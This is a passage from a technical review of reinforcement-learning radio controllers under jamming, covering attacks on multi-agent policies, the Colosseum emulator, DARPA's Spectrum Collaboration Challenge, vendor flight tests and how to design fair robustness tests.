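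Researchers have measured how much one deceived member can harm a QMIX team, but they did so in a video game. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that altering the observations of one unit in StarCraft II reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to zero. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attacking one of five units in a QMIX team also significantly reduced the team's reward and win rate.

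One deceived member should harm a radio network less than a team in a battle, because a network's total throughput is the sum over its links, while a battle is won or lost as a whole. If each channel has one active radio and a deceived radio moves onto a neighbour's channel, it directly damages two links. That is a fifth of the active links with ten channels and half with four. The other radios may then react to the collision and cause more collisions. Abolhassani and colleagues could measure the effect by giving one of their ten radios false power readings.

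Shared weights add a different risk. Every radio runs the same policy, so a false signal that fools one will probably fool every other radio with a similar observation. Suppose a signal fools a given policy 10% of the time. Ten identical radios with the same observation would fail together 10% of the time, whereas ten radios whose policies failed independently would almost never all fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a unit can usually route around one failed radio and can't if all ten fail.

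The sense-and-avoid radars have a related problem even without an attacker, because radars that follow identical rules and make similar observations tend to choose the same gap. How shared weights affect learned policies under attack has not been tested in DeepCQ+ or FASCIA.

Giving the radios different policies should reduce this risk, and can do so without hurting their coordination. In two of Elliott and colleagues' five environments, a group with one PPO radar, one deep Q-network and one M-FOS radar earned a higher average reward than any group of three identical radars. But different policies can still fail together. Gajjar and colleagues found that a pattern computed on one neural network also fooled another with a different design. Separate policies also make it harder to add radios, because each new radio needs its own training. A unit could instead train a few different policies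 before a mission and divide them among its radios, so new radios could load one of these.

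## What simulations, radio testbeds and field trials can show

Most results so far come from simulations, and only a few from real radios. Researchers can test a controller in four settings, each supporting a different kind of claim.

| Setting | What the researchers control | What it leaves out | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every signal, observation and reward | Hardware faults, processing delays and anything else missing from the model | The method can work under the stated assumptions |
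| Emulation with real radios | The signal path between each pair of radios | Antennas, long distances and movement in response to events | The software works in real time on real radios |
| Over-the-air laboratory test | The equipment, its position and the jammer | Terrain, distance and large numbers of radios | The effect survives real signals and hardware |
| Field trial | The equipment and the mission, but little of the surroundings | Exact repetition and, often, a comparison | The whole system worked in those conditions |

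A simulator gives researchers the true state of the network, so they can calculate how well the best policy would have performed. But Bonati, Johari and colleagues (2021) warn in *Colosseum* that simulations often lack fidelity, especially in how they model hardware limits and the effects of interference on applications. A simulation can also give one side information it wouldn't have in the field. In the 16-channel simulation, for example, the jammer learns whether it picked the radio's channel.

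Recorded signals can make a simulation more realistic. The simulator in *Defeating Proactive Jammers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2023) uses jamming data from real Wi-Fi cards. A recording can't react to the radio, so this approach suits jammers that transmit regardless of what the radio does. The paper notes that a radio can't evade a high-power jammer that covers the whole band.

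Small laboratory tests use real hardware but can't reproduce the scale or surroundings of a real network. They can reveal timing problems. For example, Gajjar and colleagues found that attacks computed for each input often arrived too late.

### How Colosseum emulates a radio network

Colosseum is an emulator with 128 programmable radios, each driven by its own server. The radios send their signals by cable to matching radios inside the emulator, which digitises the signals, alters them as the landscape would, and adds up everything that reaches each receiver:

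yⱼ = Σᵢ hᵢⱼ ∗ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal from radio i, hᵢⱼ describes the path from radio i to radio j, and yⱼ is what radio j receives. Convolution, written ∗, adds up delayed and weakened copies of a signal, such as echoes from buildings. A jammer is one more term in the sum, so researchers can repeat an attack under the same conditions. They also avoid the strict US rules on jamming over the air.

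The Colosseum emulator covers up to 1 square kilometre and 80 MHz of bandwidth, whereas Ray's simulated network of 20 radios covered 25 square kilometres. Each path can have at most four echoes, a limit that *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still gives. Colosseum imitates movement by loading new path data every millisecond, but researchers calculate these data before the run, so a jammer and the radios can't move in response to each other.

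*Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues, 2023) reports a measured usable range of about 43 dB between the strongest signal and the noise, a power ratio of about 20,000 to 1. The strongest jammers in the bandwidth-sharing simulation described earlier had a million times the base station's power, which would not fit in that range.

Villa and colleagues also ran the same experiments on Colosseum and on Arena, which has 64 antennas on the ceiling of an indoor laboratory. In one experiment, two Wi-Fi radios communicated over a 20 MHz channel for 60 seconds, and a jammer transmitted noise during the middle 20 seconds. The jammer and the transmitter were the same distance from the receiver. Noise 156 kHz wide cut throughput by 37–43%, and noise 10 MHz wide cut it by 94–96%. The results on the two testbeds were consistent.

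The reported similarity between the Colosseum and Arena testbeds, averaged across all experiments, was 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for SINR, where 1 is the maximum. These figures may overstate the match because the measure is a correlation, which compares the shapes of two curves but ignores their levels. If throughput on Colosseum had been exactly half of Arena's at every moment, the similarity would still have been 1. In an experiment with mobile phones, one phone's SINR differed by about 5 dB between the testbeds, yet its similarity was 0.994. Any two curves that fall when a jammer starts and recover when it stops will also correlate strongly.

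An error of 5 dB could matter to a controller. The wideband jammer lowered the SINR by about 5 dB more than the narrowband one but reduced throughput by more than twice as much, partly because it covered far more of the channel. The similarity score also allows for a time shift between the two curves, so it can miss small delays that would matter against a reactive jammer.

The experiment is good evidence that Colosseum can reproduce the effect of simple jamming. The Wi-Fi radios had no learned controller, so the experiment does not show that a policy trained on Colosseum would work as well over the air.

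### Competition and jamming in DARPA's challenge

DARPA, a US defence research agency, had Colosseum built for its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2), which ran from 2016 to 2019. Coleman, McKeever and colleagues (2019) report in *Overview of the Colosseum* that 30 teams from five countries signed up. Each team designed a network of radios that had to share a band with other teams' networks without a fixed frequency plan. By the end of SC2, a match had five teams with ten radios each.

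The teams mainly faced competition for spectrum. Coleman and colleagues describe scenarios such as a busy shopping area, a wildfire, a military sweep of a city, and a band that shrank from 20 MHz to 5 MHz. Battlefield jamming was one of the problems in the second round of the 2018 event.

*Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed* (Yim, McKeever and Barcklow, 2019) describes simple jammers that transmitted tones or noise continuously, either on fixed frequencies or sweeping across the band. Some switched between modes pseudo-randomly. The organisers did not tell the teams which frequencies the jammers would use, so the radios had to detect them. The jammers had no receivers, so they could not react to a radio or learn its behaviour.

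A simple response could cope with many such jammers. Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind third-placed Team Zylinium, writes in *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), "We do not explicitly sense jammers." Its radios measured the power on each channel and gave noisy channels a lower priority. An attacker could exploit this rule with a false signal, as in the evasion attacks described earlier.

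For most of the competition, the scoring rules discouraged teams from harming one another. Until every team in a match passed a set threshold, all received the lowest team's score. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction* (2020), by another competitor, explains that no team could win simply by being greedy. In the final round, however, each team's tournament score depended on its rank in a match. Embedded Intelligence Research says this gave teams much more reason to use spectrum aggressively, even at their rivals' expense.

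Rival teams could be more dangerous than the official jammers. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020), written by a co-leader of the winning team, GatorWings, lists "channels to jam" among the settings that the team's radio could adapt. The team's software also tried to identify the other teams from the style of their messages.

Those messages travelled over a separate wired network, on which teams reported their positions, channels and estimated scores. Coleman and colleagues explain that this network represented fibre-optic links between cell towers. No jammer could reach it, whereas a tactical network would have to send the same information by radio. The organisers checked some of the reports, but teams above the threshold did not have to give their true scores.

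An enemy could exploit some of the cooperative behaviour that the competition rewarded. When a protected receiver reported too much interference, Zylinium's master radio signalled the other nine to stop transmitting until the problem cleared. An enemy that forged such a report could silence most of the network. Shea lists security and privacy among the problems left for work after SC2.

### What the winning team learned about learning

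DARPA (2019) credited GatorWings' one-point victory partly to reinforcement learning. But according to Shea, the other teams changed their strategies quickly in the last few weeks and the trained model could not catch up, so GatorWings switched to an expert system, which follows human-written rules. The two accounts may refer to different parts or versions of the software, but Shea's shows how quickly a trained policy can go out of date when opponents adapt.

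Machine learning made only some of the decisions even before the switch. The radio had 40 channels and 10 time slots, which gave it 400 blocks of spectrum for sometimes more than 100 streams of traffic. GatorWings tried both machine learning and hand-designed methods for choosing channels, then used conventional optimisation to decide which traffic to send in each block.

Shea also says there was too little data to train and check the models. Colosseum runs in real time, so collecting data is slow. A thousand runs of one 15-minute scenario with 50 radios would take more than five days, even with two runs at once. Shea therefore recommends a simulator that needs fewer resources. *ACHEM* (2026) takes this approach by emulating both the radios and the signal paths in software. This avoids the cost and fixed size of a hardware emulator but leaves out the radio hardware.

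Colosseum moved to Northeastern University after the 2019 final. Researchers there have used it to develop learned O-RAN controllers, as in *ColO-RAN* (2021), without risking a commercial network. *ESWORD* (2023) connected a dedicated jammer that could attack any radio in an emulated cellular network.

*Recurrent Neural Network-based Anti-jamming Framework for Defense Against Multiple Jamming Policies* (2022) tests a learned defence against random, sweeping and reactive jammers in a scenario based on SC2. More than 90% of transmissions succeeded when the jammers covered 30% of the spectrum, and 80% succeeded when they covered 70%. A user who picked channels at random would succeed about 30% of the time at 70% coverage. But the second test was not harder in every respect, because the sweeping jammer is predictable and the reactive jammer attacked the same number of channels in both tests.

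### Flight tests and company plans

In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI in which uncrewed aircraft detected electromagnetic threats and responded without human input. L3Harris's DiSCO system shared data about the threats. Shield AI's Hivemind software, on board one aircraft, then sent the aircraft that followed through a safer area. Shield AI (2026) published the same announcement, which is therefore not independent confirmation.

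The companies' claim is about sensing threats and changing route, which is different from keeping a radio network working under attack. The aircraft must have exchanged some data, but L3Harris does not say whether anyone jammed that link. It also does not give the number of flights, the strength of the threats, the delay or data lost, or the results of a simpler system on the same route. The aircraft also carried equipment for electronic attack, but a successful attack on an enemy's radios would not show that a learned controller can protect friendly ones.

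An L3Harris announcement from March 2026 describes a simulation that included real hardware. The company says the environment "replicated real-world conditions", but does not say how it checked this. The later flight took place on a live range, so it is stronger evidence that the parts work together.

One successful trial is weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Showing a success rate above 90% at the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and the result applies only to conditions like those of the trials.

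Bittium, a Finnish company that makes military radios, has plans closer to learned control. In Shephard Media's *AI-enhanced combat radios*, which Bittium sponsored, product director Matti Passoja says that AI could choose and adjust a radio's channels "on the fly". Bittium also wants ordinary radios to act as sensors that detect unknown transmissions. It bought 24.9% of the AI company MarshallAI in September 2025, and the two are developing the technology together. The article contains no test results. More sensors could help a unit find a jammer, but they would also give an adversary more sensors to deceive.

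### A sound test of robustness

Suppose researchers want to know whether a learned controller protects ten radios from jamming. They need to test the controller and a simple, non-learning defence, each with and without the jammer. Without the unattacked runs, they cannot tell whether low throughput comes from the attack or from a poor controller.

DARPA used a similar comparison in the last round of the 2018 event, requiring each team's radios to score higher in their intelligent mode than in a non-intelligent mode. However, a team that designs both modes has little reason to make the non-intelligent one good. Learning can look far more useful than it is when compared with a poor fixed setting, such as full power in the two-radio simulation described at the start.

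Researchers should also state the attacker's power, the bandwidth and share of time it can jam, what it can observe, and how long it can train. A claim that a radio "resists jamming" means little without these details. Villa and colleagues' two jammers stood in the same place, but one cut throughput by about 40% and the other by about 95%.

Researchers should then retrain the attacker against the finished defence, rewarding it for damage as well as for matching the radio's channel. Otherwise the defence may look stronger than it is, as the policy ensemble for dividing bandwidth did in the equal-power test against a jammer with only one policy. They should report the most damaging attacker they find, even if it is a random jammer rather than one that learns.

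Some jammers should remain secret until the designers have finished the controller. SC2 only partly met this requirement. Teams practised on versions of the scenarios before each formal event, but they did not know the jammers' settings, and the final round added new obstacles. A stricter test would include types of jammer that the controller never trained against, such as a reactive jammer if it trained only against sweeping ones.

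The results should include the worst service as well as the average. Suppose each of the ten radios sends data over its own link, and the tests give these results in megabits per second:

| Controller | Average without jamming | Average under jamming | Worst link under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Learned | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 |

Under jamming, all ten links carry 0.80 with the simple rule, while with the learned controller nine carry 0.90 and the tenth carries nothing. The learned controller has the higher average both with and without jamming, but the simple rule is better if the radio that was cut off belongs to the unit calling for help.

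A total score can hide the same problem. Zylinium's software chose which traffic streams to serve by comparing the points each was worth with the capacity it needed, and did not attempt the rest. This made sense in the competition, but the highest-scoring choice could leave some users without service.

An average over time can also hide an outage, since a link that fails for six minutes in an hour still works 90% of the time. SC2 dealt with this by awarding points for a stream only after it had met its requirements for a set number of one-second periods in a row. If that number were ten, a jammer that spoiled one second in every eleven would reduce the score to zero, although the stream met its requirements 91% of the time. Researchers could use a similar rule to measure recovery, by timing how long each link takes to return to steady service after the jamming stops. This would avoid the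 long running averages that exaggerated recovery times in the bandwidth-sharing tests.

To show with 95% confidence that a total outage happens in fewer than 1% of runs, researchers need about 300 runs without one. Colosseum has enough radios to run eleven groups of ten at once, each with a jammer, so 300 ten-minute runs would take about five hours plus set-up time. Testing each of four controllers against each of five jammers this way would take about four days, roughly as long as the 450 matches at the 2018 event took. Training the jammers would take longer, but much of it could be done in a simulator.

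Military users may not want to publish their frequencies, power levels or data rates. They could still report the average service and the worst link's service under jamming as fractions of their levels without jamming, and the longest outage as a fraction of the mission's length.
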